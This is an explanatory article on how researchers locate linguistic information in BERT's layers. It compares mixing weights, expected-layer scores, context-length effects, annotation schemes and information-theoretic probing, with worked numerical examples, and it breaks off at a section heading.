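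One would also expect smooth curves from similar layers alone. How much a training step changes a layer's score depends on the layer's current weight and on how its vector differs from the mix. The scores of two layers with equal starting weights and nearly the same vectors therefore change almost identically throughout training. If BERT computed a property entirely at layer 10 and the layers above preserved it, the weights could still rise and fall smoothly over a wide range of layers. A broad hump in the weights is therefore compatible with both gradual processing and a single step whose result persists.

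### One set of weights for every sentence

The probe learns one set of weights for each task and applies it to every example. Niu and colleagues object that this hides differences between sentences. Those differences could be large in coreference, where pronouns require context but repeated names can be matched without it. If half the examples were easiest to label from layer 4 and half from layer 20, a probe might give each of these layers nearly half the weight. The center of gravity would then be about layer 12, which is not the best layer for any example.

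The weights also reflect only what reduced the probe's error on the training data, so a layer with a large weight may not be as useful on new sentences. Some training examples influence the weights more than others. Once the probe labels an example correctly with high confidence, that example contributes little to the remaining error and has little effect on further training. Harder examples may therefore pull the weights toward the layers that help with them, even when lower layers can solve most of the task.

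A center of gravity of 15 therefore does not mean that BERT resolves the average example at layer 15. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are learned parameters and do not describe a distribution over examples. To estimate the layer at which an example can first be labeled correctly, they had to limit which layers the probe could use and score its predictions on sentences outside the training data.

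## The second measure: cumulative scores and the expected layer

For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer of BERT-large than the last. Probe 0 receives only the word-piece embeddings (layer 0), probe 1 also receives layer 1, and so on up to probe 24, which receives every layer. Each probe learns its own mixing weights and classifier. The researchers then measured how much the score improved with each added layer.

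A simpler design would train a separate probe on each layer, as Liu and colleagues had done. Tenney and colleagues give two reasons why this would not show where an example first becomes solvable. The information about a span may be spread across several layers. Information may also disappear in higher layers, so a probe on layer 20 alone could fail on a word that was easy to label from layer 8, which a cumulative probe can still use.

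De Vries and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on Dutch text for *What's so special about BERT's layers?*. They found that at some layers, the single-layer probe's accuracy fell while the cumulative probe's rose. They suggest that these layers add new information and make some older information harder to read. Judged by single-layer scores alone, these layers would appear only to lose information.

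Consecutive probes are also almost the same size, because each new layer adds only one mixing score. A better result is therefore unlikely to come from a larger classifier.

### From scores to an expected layer

Let S(ℓ) be the cumulative score, which is the F1 score of the probe with access to layers 0 to ℓ. The differential score is the change when layer ℓ becomes available:

Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)

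The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these changes:

expected layer = ( 1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L) ) / ( Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L) )

The denominator equals S(L) − S(0), the total gain from context. The table shows the calculation with invented scores for an encoder with four layers above layer 0.

| Layer | Cumulative score | Differential score | Layer × differential score |
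|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | | |
| 1 | 86 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 88 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 89 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 90 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 17 |

The expected layer is 17/10 = 1.7. If the scores were percentages of correct answers, and each probe still solved every example that probes with fewer layers solved, this would be the average layer at which context made an example solvable. Out of 100 examples, the probes would solve 80 from the words alone and ten more with context: six at layer 1, two at layer 2, and one each at layers 3 and 4.

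The formula leaves out the 80 examples that need no context and the ten that no probe solves. Tenney and colleagues excluded both kinds of example to focus on what the contextual layers contribute. If the 80 easy examples counted as solved at layer 0, the average would drop to 17/90, or about 0.2. Every task would then have a value close to zero, and the differences between tasks would depend mostly on how often a word's label can be predicted without context.

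Because of this exclusion, the expected layer can describe a small minority of examples. Probe 0 already gives 89% of tokens the right part of speech. In the edge-probing paper, a probe with all of BERT-large's layers reached an F1 of 96.9, so the expected layer for part of speech depends on roughly eight points of improvement. Those points come mostly from words such as "watch", which can be a noun or a verb.

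### Early gains in BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues report the same order for the expected layer as for the mixing weights: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. For many tasks, the differential scores are largest in layers 1 to 7, so most of the examples that need context become solvable in the bottom third of the network.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can predict many labels from shallow statistics, while harder examples may need much higher layers. For instance, a semantic role probe could often label a noun just before an active verb as Arg0 without analyzing the whole sentence.

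The pipeline order is therefore an order of averages. In a conventional pipeline, a coreference component that uses parses can run only after the parser has finished. In BERT, the scores for several tasks rise together in the low layers, and the tasks differ in how much they improve in the higher layers. Coreference can have a later expected layer even if many coreference examples become solvable before the last difficult dependencies.

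Relation classification and semantic proto-roles improve gradually across nearly all the layers. If every layer of BERT-large added exactly the same amount, the expected layer would be

(1 + 2 + … + 24) / 24 = 12.5.

Like the center of gravity, the expected layer can be near the middle for a task with no particular location. If every layer adds the same gain, the expected layer is half a layer above the center of gravity for equal mixing weights, because layer 0 has no differential score. For the 12 layers of BERT-base, this value is 6.5, although Aoyama and Schneider (2022) give it as layer 6 in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*.

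Aoyama and Schneider used the formula without training any probes. They hid the 55,590 tokens in a collection of English web reviews one at a time and fed the output of each BERT-base layer directly to the model's word predictor. The expected layer was 3.68 for predicting a word with the right part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the original word.

Within a single task, the expected layer varied by more than this gap of about 1.5 layers. For predicting the right part of speech, it was 1.80 when the hidden word was a particle, such as "not", and 6.68 when it was a proper noun. The average for a task therefore depends heavily on which words the dataset contains. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because each prediction here used one layer alone. Aoyama and Schneider also point out that BERT's training prepares only the final layer for word prediction, so a low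 layer may contain information that the word predictor cannot use.

### The position of entities

The abstract that Tenney and colleagues published places entities between parsing and semantic roles, but an earlier version on Google's research site leaves out entities. In BERT-large, the expected layer for entities falls between those for constituents and dependencies. The published order is therefore correct only if "parsing" means labeling constituents.

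The expected layer for entities is low because many examples become solvable at layer 1. Higher layers then add a series of small improvements. Tenney and colleagues suggest that these gains may involve fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organization or to a geopolitical entity like a country or city. "Washington" in a news report can mean either a city or a government, and a neighboring word may not be enough to tell which.

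An average represents this kind of distribution badly. Suppose context adds five points to the entity score, three of them at layer 1 and the other two spread evenly over layers 2 to 24. The even part has an average layer of 13, so the expected layer is

(3 × 1 + 2 × 13) / 5 = 5.8.

Layers 5 and 6 would each add less than a tenth of a point, yet the summary would point to them.

Neither step depends on the other, so finding entities below dependencies is only weak evidence against a pipeline in general, but it does weaken the claim that BERT reproduces the exact sequence given in the abstract. The position of these two tasks is also not very stable. After reproducing the main 2019 findings in BERT-base, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) found in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that it can change with context length.

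### Why the mixing weights point to higher layers

The largest differential scores in BERT-large are in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights cluster in layers 9 to 20. Both can be accurate because they measure different things.

Consider an invented task on a 24-layer encoder. The cumulative score starts at 80, rises by six points at layer 2, by two at layer 5 and by two at layer 14, and otherwise stays level. The expected layer is

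(6 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 14) / 10 = 5.

Now suppose layer 14 still contains everything that the lower layers made readable. The complete information is available only from layer 14 onward, so a probe with access to the whole network may put most of its weight on layer 14 and the layers just above it. Its center of gravity could easily be 15, even though the expected layer is low because most of the improvement came early.

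The 2019 results fit this explanation. Tenney and colleagues observe that the highest mixing weights fall on or just after the highest layers that still improve the score, especially when the weights are concentrated. The center of gravity therefore tends to reflect the layers that help with the hardest examples, while the many easier examples pull the expected layer down.

The two measures also have different weaknesses. Fayyaz and colleagues found that vector length can distort mixing weights, but it should affect the cumulative scores much less. Those scores depend only on a probe's predictions, and a probe can give a layer of long vectors a small weight and still make the same predictions. The expected layer, however, depends on small differences between separately trained probes, whereas the mixing weights come from a single probe.

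Both measures give roughly the same order, which is some evidence that the order does not come from a flaw in one of them. But both use the same kind of probe and the same annotated datasets, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If coreference examples in those datasets are harder for some reason other than their place in a pipeline, both measures may assign coreference to a high layer.

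### The gain still to come

Another way to write the expected layer makes it easier to see which scores affect it most. A point of improvement that arrives at layer 3 is still missing at layers 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying it by 3, as the original formula does, is the same as counting it once for each of those layers. The expected layer is therefore the sum, over layers 0 to L−1, of the share of the total gain still to come:

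expected layer = sum over k from 0 to L−1 of ( S(L) − S(k) ) / ( S(L) − S(0) )

In the four-layer example with scores of 80, 86, 88, 89 and 90, all of the gain remains after layer 0, 40% after layer 1, 20% after layer 2 and 10% after layer 3. These shares add up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.7, as before.

The score of the last probe, S(L), appears in every term of the sum. Take the 24-layer example above, with a total gain of 10 points and an expected layer of 5. If the last layer alone added another half point, this half point would still be missing at all 24 layers from 0 to 23. The result would become

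(50 + 24 × 0.5) / 10.5 = 5.9.

The same half point matters far less in an intermediate score. The table shows how the expected layer of 5 changes when one probe scores half a point higher and the others stay the same.

| Probe that scores half a point higher | Calculation | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 only | 49.5 / 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Any one probe between the first and the last | 49.5 / 10 | 4.95 |
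| All layers | 62 / 10.5 | 5.9 |

An error in an intermediate score almost cancels out, because it raises one differential score and lowers the next by the same amount, but an error in the last probe's score is not offset.

A small gain at a late layer shifts the expected layer most for tasks with a small total gain. In the edge-probing paper, context from BERT-large raised the entity score by only 4.7 points. If a task with that gain had an expected layer of 5, an extra half point at layer 24 would move it to 6.8. For relation classification, with a gain of 26.2 points, the same change would move it only from 5 to about 5.4. The shift could be larger for entities in the Dutch experiments in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, where accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1%, so the total gain could be at most 1.2 points.

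Training each probe several times would show how large such errors are in practice. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained each probe with five random seeds when it used the expected layer to study how parse trees develop in BERT. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear map on a cumulative mix of vectors so that the distance between two words matched the number of links between them in the tree. They then built a tree from those distances and measured the proportion of correct links.

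In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases such as the subject and object had a lower expected layer than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This ordering is within a single pipeline step, and it held across the sentence types tested. All the sentences had one clause, and an automatic parser had labeled them.

The expected layers in BERT-large were only slightly higher than those in BERT-base. BERT-large has twice as many layers, so they should have been about twice as high if it spread the same process proportionally over its layers. The "stretching effect" that Tenney and colleagues saw in the mixing weights therefore does not appear in the expected layers. *Derivational Probing* describes the original measure as broadly characterizing different abilities rather than locating the exact layer where BERT builds a particular structure.

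### When an extra layer lowers the score

In principle, adding a layer should never make a cumulative probe worse, because the probe could give the new layer almost no weight and make nearly the same predictions. But during training, the probe may learn to rely on patterns in the new layer that help with the training examples and mislead it on new text. Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop for this reason, particularly in the last one or two layers. In the Dutch and multilingual models of *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, some later layers also had negative differential scores, mostly where the mixing weights were falling.

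A negative score probably results from a fault in the probe's training. It does not show that BERT loses the information at that layer, because the probe still has access to all the layers below. These drops tend to occur in the top layers, where the formula multiplies them by the largest layer numbers. If the last layer in the 24-layer example lowered the score by half a point, the expected layer would fall from 5 to (50 − 12) / 9.5 = 4.

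Larger drops can make the result meaningless. With four layers and cumulative scores of 80, 88, 88, 88 and 85, the differential scores are 8, 0, 0 and −3. The expected layer is then

(8 × 1 − 3 × 4) / 5 = −0.8,

which is below the input. Negative scores also cause trouble for K, the measure of how concentrated the values are, because a negative share has no logarithm in the ordinary sense.

One correction is to count a drop as zero and then credit later layers only for improvement beyond the best score so far. In this example, the expected layer becomes 1, where all the improvement occurs. But the best of several noisy scores is likely to be too high by luck, so this correction introduces its own error. Averaging each score over repeated training runs would be safer, but it would require training many more probes, and a single series for BERT-large already takes 25 per task.

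### Why it is not a true expectation

In statistics, an expectation is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Tenney and colleagues call their expected layer a pseudo-expectation because the F1 score is not an average over examples. They interpret it as roughly the layer at which the probe correctly labels an example that needs at least one contextual layer.

F1 can rise when a probe merely drops wrong labels. The earlier example probe, with 90 correct labels, 10 wrong ones and 20 misses, has an F1 of 85.7. If one more layer lets it drop the 10 wrong labels without finding any new correct ones, its F1 rises to 180/200, or 90, and that layer gets 4.3 points of credit.

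Plain accuracy would remove this problem, but the differential score would still be a net change. If adding a layer corrects three examples in a hundred and spoils one, its differential score is two percentage points. An example could also be solved at layer 3, missed when layer 6 is added and solved again at layer 9, and the cumulative scores would not show that these changes happened to the same example. To estimate the average layer directly, researchers would have to follow each example through the series and decide whether to count the first correct answer or the point after which the answer stays correct.

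Even that average would treat the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 23 to layer 24, although layer numbers may only show the order of the layers. Two tasks with expected layers of 4 and 6 would be two layers apart, but the network might change its vectors more in one of those layers than in the other.

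## How context length and annotation choices change the order of tasks

A task's expected layer depends on which examples the dataset contains. If most pronouns in a coreference dataset stood next to the nouns they refer to, the expected layer for coreference would probably be lower than in a dataset where twenty words separate them. Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much such differences can change the order of tasks. They reproduced the main pattern of the 2019 scores in BERT-base, but they question whether a task's layer depends on how syntactic or semantic the task is.

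### Measuring context length

Slobodkin and colleagues define context length as the minimum number of tokens a model must process to make a prediction. In practice, they use the distance between the first and last token of the marked span or spans. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", "Disney" is the fifth word and "it" is the eighth, so the coreference question has a context length of 3. The phrase "is a global brand" also has a context length of 3, and the name "Disney" has one of 0.

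This distance leaves out some of the context a prediction may need. "Washington" has a context length of 0 whether it means the city or the government, although the word that shows which is meant may be at the other end of the sentence.

The experiments cover seven of the eight tasks from 2019, leaving out part-of-speech tagging, where every example would have a context length of 0 anyway. For each task, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the probes on the complete dataset and sorted only the test examples by length. This takes much less computation than training separate probes for each length. But if most training examples are short, the probes may work better on short examples, and their results on long ones may not show how early in BERT's layers the relevant information becomes available.

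They first calculated the expected layer from only the shortest examples, then raised the maximum length one token at a time. The expected layer rose most clearly for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, which all mark two spans. Greater length usually puts more words between the spans, and the probe doesn't receive the vectors of those words. In entity and constituent labeling, greater length means a longer span, and the probe receives the vectors of all its tokens. This may be why length affects these two tasks less clearly, but it doesn't explain why proto-roles, which also involve two words, are not among the four.

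For a closer comparison, they binned the test examples by length (0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and so on), with a last bin for everything longer. A width of three was the narrowest that left at least 1% of a task's examples in every bin.

### Lower at every length but higher overall

Differences in length can reverse the order of two tasks. In the invented data below, dependencies have a lower expected layer than entities among both short and long examples. Context raises the score by the same number of points in all four groups.

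| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of short examples | Share of long examples | Expected layer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 40% | 60% | 4.8 |
| Entities | 4 | 7 | 90% | 10% | 4.3 |

The overall values are 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8 for dependencies and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3 for the other task. Dependencies are one layer lower at each length but half a layer higher overall, because a larger share of their examples is long. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

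If context helps more at some lengths than at others, the shares alone no longer give the right average. Suppose the score is accuracy. Let p(b) be the share of a task's examples in bin b, and let S(ℓ, b) be the accuracy in that bin of the probe with access to layers 0 to ℓ. The accuracy on all examples is then

S(ℓ) = sum over b of p(b) × S(ℓ, b).

The gain from each added layer is an average of the gains in the bins, with the same weights:

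Δ(ℓ) = sum over b of p(b) × Δ(ℓ, b).

Let G(b) be the total gain from context in bin b, which is S(L, b) − S(0, b), and let E(b) be the expected layer calculated from that bin alone. By the definition of the expected layer, the sum of ℓ × Δ(ℓ, b) over all layers equals G(b) × E(b). Substituting this into the formula for the whole dataset gives

expected layer = ( sum over b of p(b) × G(b) × E(b) ) / ( sum over b of p(b) × G(b) ).

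A bin's weight is its share of examples multiplied by its total gain. This product is proportional to the net number of examples in the bin that context makes solvable. A bin with many examples has little influence if the words alone are enough to label most of them.

As a result, the order can reverse even when both datasets have exactly the same lengths. Keep the expected layers from the table, but give each task 80 short examples and 20 long ones. For dependencies, context makes four short and four long examples solvable. For entities, it makes eight short examples and one long one solvable. The expected layers are

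dependencies: (4 × 3 + 4 × 6) / 8 = 4.5
entities: (8 × 4 + 1 × 7) / 9 = 4.33.

Dependencies again come out higher overall, although they are lower in both bins. Giving two datasets the same lengths is therefore not enough. Researchers also have to compare the tasks within each bin.

The derivation is exact for accuracy but only approximate for the F1 scores in these experiments. The overall F1 score is also a weighted average of the F1 scores in the bins, but the weights depend partly on how many labels each probe assigns, so they can change between layers.

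### Giving two tasks the same lengths

Slobodkin and colleagues compared pairs of tasks with a quantity from causal statistics called the natural direct effect. They treat context length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of task affects the expected layer. The natural direct effect is the difference that remains when both tasks have the same distribution of lengths. For tasks A and B, with the lengths of A imposed on both, it is

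NDE(A → B) = sum over c of [ E(c, B) − E(c, A) ] × P(c | A),

where E(c, A) is the expected layer of task A in length bin c, and P(c | A) is the share of A's examples in that bin. In the table above, with dependencies as A and entities as B, it is 0.4 × (4 − 3) + 0.6 × (7 − 6) = 1. This recovers the one-layer difference at each length, whereas the ordinary difference is 4.3 − 4.8 = −0.5.

This effect was calculated twice for every pair of tasks, once with each task's context lengths. One difference between tasks became more than 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers. Another shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers, and some pairs reversed order.

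The more than 50-fold increase is so large because the two tasks started almost level. A change of 1.24 layers produced it, so they were originally at most about 0.025 layers apart. The 1.24-layer change is more informative than the ratio, because BERT-base has only 12 layers and many tasks lie close together. The pair whose difference shrank by 86% started about 0.85 layers apart and ended about 0.12 apart.

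Length may not account for all of these changes. The natural direct effect weights each bin by its share of examples, while the ordinary expected layer also weights it by its gain. In the example, the ordinary difference between entities and dependencies is −0.17 and the natural direct effect is 1, even though both tasks have 80 short and 20 long examples. Some of the reported changes could therefore reflect how much context helps at each length rather than how common each length is.

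### How much the 196 rankings allow

Slobodkin and colleagues tested how much the order can change by taking each task's lowest and highest expected layer across the length bins. Depending on which examples are chosen, a task's overall expected layer can fall anywhere between the two. Combining these ranges gives 196 possible rankings of the seven tasks.

Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but even choosing a different mix of context lengths for each task can produce only 196 of them, less than 4%. Some of those 196 may be due to chance, because a bin can contain as little as 1% of a task's examples, and a noisy score in a small bin widens the range.

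Still, the pipeline order is not the only one that survives. Relation classification and proto-roles are not part of the traditional sequence. Even if they could go anywhere, each order of the other five tasks would allow only 6 × 7 = 42 rankings of all seven. Since 196 is more than four times 42, the rankings must include at least five different orders of constituents, dependencies, entities, semantic roles and coreference. Slobodkin and colleagues give an example that runs from constituents through dependencies, semantic roles, relation classification, entities and coreference to proto-roles. Only entities are out of place among the pipeline tasks.

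The paper's two extreme cases support the pipeline more than one would expect from the number 196. In the first, entities have a higher expected layer than dependencies in every length bin. The order reverses only when all the dependency examples have lengths of at least 9 and all the entity examples have lengths of 3 to 5. In the second, semantic roles have a higher expected layer than constituents in every bin. The order reverses when all the semantic role examples have lengths of 0 to 2 and all the constituent examples have lengths of at least 9.

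At equal lengths, then, both pairs are in pipeline order. For entities, this agrees with the sequence in the abstract by Tenney and colleagues, although the comparison comes from the smaller model. The overall expected layer for BERT-large put entities below dependencies, contrary to that sequence. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the 2019 results do not necessarily show a pipeline. Their extreme cases support this as a criticism of the overall expected layer, but they are not evidence that BERT handles either pair in the opposite order.

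### Whether length is part of the task

Whether to remove the effect of length depends on what a researcher wants to know. Coreference often links distant words because writers keep returning to things they mentioned earlier. A researcher who wants to find the layer at which references in ordinary news text usually become readable should keep the lengths that occur in such text, because a dataset containing only neighboring mentions would leave out the distant ones.

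In a pipeline, semantic roles come after syntax because they build on it, so some difference in expected layer should remain between the two at equal context lengths. If distance were the only cause, as in a network that gathers information from further away at each layer, tasks with the same context length should have about the same expected layer. In both extreme cases a difference remained at every length, so the distance between the marked words does not fully explain the order of those pairs. The remaining difference could still have causes other than a pipeline, such as the number of labels, their frequency or the amount of training data.

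Some differences in length come from the source texts rather than the tasks. For instance, the dependency examples come from a different text collection than those for the other pipeline tasks. If sentences in one collection are longer, its tasks may get higher expected layers for that reason alone, which would confound the comparison whichever question one asks.

Comparing tasks at equal lengths has a drawback too, because it can select unusual examples. Coreference within two tokens includes cases like "Mary hurt herself", where grammar almost determines the answer, and a constituent of ten or more tokens is often a whole clause. Results at these lengths may not generalize well to typical coreference or phrases.

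### Three ways to label the same roles

Dataset builders also choose the labels. Linguists disagree about which semantic roles exist, and their annotation schemes label the same sentences differently. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) compared three schemes in *A Matter of Framing* to test whether the choice of scheme affects which layers a probe uses.

PropBank uses numbered roles for all verbs. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and uses about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Experiencer. FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles. In "Mary bought a car", Mary is Arg0 in PropBank, Agent in VerbNet and Buyer in FrameNet. In "Mary saw a car", she is still Arg0 in PropBank but is an Experiencer in VerbNet.

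Kuznetsov and Gurevych used texts annotated in all three schemes. The English data contained 23,900 predicate-argument pairs and the German data 5,500. Because all three schemes label the same pairs, context length is identical across them and cannot explain any difference between them. The number of labels does vary, with 5 for PropBank, 23 for VerbNet and 189 for FrameNet in the English probes.

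They probed multilingual BERT, a 12-layer version trained on text in many languages. Their probe was simpler than the 2019 one, using only the first word piece of each word and a single linear map instead of a two-layer network. It also learned separate mixing weights for the predicate and the argument, whereas the 2019 probes applied one set to both spans. For each task, the table gives the average layer printed in their plot of the mixing weights. This number appears to be the center of gravity.

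| Label to predict | Token the weights apply to | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary form and part of speech | the word itself | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Part of speech | the word itself | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Dependency | governing word | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| Dependency | dependent word | 5.57 | 5.99 |
| PropBank role | predicate | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet role | predicate | 4.28 | 5.24 |
| FrameNet role | predicate | 4.36 | 5.13 |
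| PropBank role | argument | 6.11 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet role | argument | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet role | argument | 6.16 | 5.75 |

In English, the annotation scheme hardly affects the argument's center but shifts the predicate's by more than a layer. With PropBank labels, the predicate's center lies between the two values for dependencies. With VerbNet or FrameNet labels, it falls below the center for part of speech. Kuznetsov and Gurevych describe PropBank as the scheme most closely tied to syntax, so this result is surprising if one expects more semantic labels to need higher layers.

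Their explanation is that VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on the verb's group, so the probe relies on information about the verb's meaning, which is available in low layers. But the word's identity, without its sense in context, could be enough to shift the weights toward lower layers, because knowing that the verb is "bought" already rules out most of the 189 FrameNet roles.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych see a pipeline within the task itself, because traditional systems for semantic roles also identified the sense of the predicate before labeling its arguments. But the result makes it harder to give semantic roles as a whole a single place in the 2019 order. The English predicate and argument centers average 5.8 for PropBank, 5.2 for VerbNet and 5.3 for FrameNet. The same average for dependencies is 5.5. Semantic roles would therefore come after dependencies with PropBank labels but before them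 with VerbNet or FrameNet labels. These averages only roughly indicate what the 2019 experiment, which used numbered PropBank-style roles, might have found with different labels, because a probe with shared weights would not necessarily arrive at the same midpoints.

Most of the centers for arguments are within 0.2 of 6, the value that equal weights would give, so they are weak evidence of location. Kuznetsov and Gurevych also compare the shapes of the weights and find that the weights for English arguments resemble those for dependencies and part of speech.

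In German, the predicate centers for the three schemes are almost the same. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the corpus, whose PropBank labels came from a partly automatic conversion of FrameNet annotations. A numbered role therefore has a consistent meaning within a FrameNet group rather than across all verbs, which makes the German PropBank task slightly different from the English one. Accuracy was also much lower in German, at 71% for PropBank roles compared with 96% in English, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute to the smaller amount of training data.

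Grouping labels in a dataset can also hide differences between them. When Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed 11 semantic proto-role properties separately, the argument weights for some of them followed the pattern for dependencies. Most of these were typical of agents, such as acting deliberately, and annotators tend to assign them to grammatical subjects. The nearly uniform weights that Tenney and colleagues found for proto-roles may therefore partly result from combining properties that a probe reads from different layers.

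### When the scheme also changes the length

The choice of syntactic annotation scheme can also change context length. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two dependency schemes on the same sentences in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly. Its surface-syntactic variant (SUD) gives more links to function words such as prepositions. In "Mary sat on the old chair", UD links "sat" to "chair", four words away. SUD links "sat" to "on", the next word, and "on" to "chair".

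Across the 13 languages, the average distance between linked words was 3.14 in UD and 3.00 in SUD. In the English Web Treebank, which supplied the dependency examples in the 2019 study, the averages were 3.13 and 2.94. The expected layer for dependencies rises with this distance, so the choice of scheme could shift that layer slightly even if BERT encoded both kinds of link equally well.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes on each layer of multilingual BERT to reconstruct the dependency tree and measured the share of words the probe linked to the right governing word. They did not calculate expected layers. From layer 3 upward, scores were higher for UD than for SUD, by up to three percentage points at layer 7. When they trained full parsers on the two schemes, the difference was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant, so SUD does not seem to be harder to parse in general.

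In this comparison, the annotation scheme affected the probes' scores more than it affected which layers scored highest, generally layers 7 and 8. The large shift that Kuznetsov and Gurevych found for English predicates may therefore be specific to role labels that depend on the verb. Testing this for the 2019 order would require calculating expected layers for several schemes on the same sentences, separately for each context length. Niu and colleagues could not do this in their later reanalysis because they used the published 2019 results, which combine all context lengths and use one scheme per task.

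## Where information first appears and where it is easiest to read

BERT computes each layer from the one below, so everything in layer 10 was already present in some form in layer 9, and before that in the words of the sentence. A higher layer therefore can't contain more linguistic information than a lower one, in the strict sense used in information theory, even when a probe scores better on it.

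Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this point into an objection to probing. They measure information as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a vector R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before the vector R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is the information R carries about T, and by the data-processing inequality, no computation on R can increase it. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the vectors, so BERT's output contains exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text.

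The theorem applies to all of a layer's vectors together. An edge probe receives only the vectors inside the marked spans, so the total information available to it can rise at layer 1, where context first enters the vectors. But if each vector is already unique at layer 1, it identifies the whole sentence, and total information stays constant from there to the top. Every task would then have the same curve, with at most one rise, at layer 1. Real probing curves differ between tasks because probes can extract only some of the information.

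Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how large this limitation can be. They estimated how much information about part of speech multilingual BERT's vectors contain in 11 languages, training 50 neural probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Under the uniqueness assumption, the word can be recovered from BERT's vector, so that vector must contain at least as much information as the word's context-free fastText vector. Yet BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. If the assumption holds, the probes failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors.

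Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT. They recommend studying how easily information can be extracted, and cite one paper as a possible attempt to define ease of extraction.

### Information that a probe can use

That paper is by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They first fix the set V of prediction functions that an observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise, −log f(y | x), of the best function f in that set. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the input brings:

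I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. With a smaller set, computation can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much total information as the decrypted one but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They describe this increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful account, in which processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information.

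For example, suppose a word is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, so its tag carries 1 bit of information. At layer 1, its vector consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The word is a noun when the two numbers are equal and a verb when they differ. Measured in bits, the best linear probe does no better than guessing, so usable information is zero. Layer 2 stores the product of the two numbers, which is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, so a linear probe can obtain the full bit. A probe with a hidden layer could obtain it at layer 1.

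The tag would therefore appear to emerge at layer 2 with one probe and at layer 1 with the other, although the network is the same. Likewise, the 2019 order is the order in which labels become readable to the small network that Tenney and colleagues trained. The order still has some meaning, since BERT's own layers are also limited in what they can extract from the layer below, but their limits may differ from the probe's.

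### Giving the probe the word as well

Usable information can decrease as well as increase from one layer to the next. A high layer might preserve what context reveals about a word's part of speech while making the word itself harder to identify. A part-of-speech probe would then score worse on that layer, even though the contextual information was intact.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, separate the two effects by giving the probe the layer 0 vector along with the vector under study. They compare two ways of measuring the gain over layer 0:

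baselined gain = score of layer ℓ − score of layer 0

conditional gain = score of layers 0 and ℓ together − score of layer 0

Suppose the words alone give the right tag for 90 tokens out of 100, and a layer encodes the tags of only the other 10. Ignoring lucky guesses, a probe gets 10 tags right from the layer alone and 100 from the layer and the words together. The baselined gain is then 10 − 90 = −80, and the conditional gain is 100 − 90 = 10. Only the conditional gain shows that the layer adds information that the words don't provide.

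Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model with BERT's architecture and a revised training procedure. They used linear probes and scored them in bits of usable information. The table gives the gains over layer 0, calculated from their published scores.

| Task | Baselined, best layer | Baselined, layer 12 | Conditional, best layer | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
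| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.219 (layer 4) | 0.175 | 0.227 (layer 8) | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | 0.841 (layer 4) | 0.722 | 0.873 (layer 4) | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 (layers 4–6) | 0.200 | 0.228 (layer 5) | 0.206 |

The gain for part of speech fell by a fifth between layer 4 and the top layer on the baselined measure, but by less than 4% from its best layer on the conditional measure. Most of the apparent decline was therefore in information that the word itself provides. Conditioning had a similar effect in ELMo, where it shrank the gap between the first and second contextual layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. It made less difference to dependency labels and hardly any to entities.

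The conditional gain for part of speech varies by only 0.002 bits between layers 4 and 10, so a tiny difference decides which layer counts as the peak. The peak is therefore almost no evidence of where the network computes the tag. This matters when ranking these tasks by their best conditional layer, which would put part of speech last, after dependencies and entities, contrary to the pipeline.

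### Four measures on one curve

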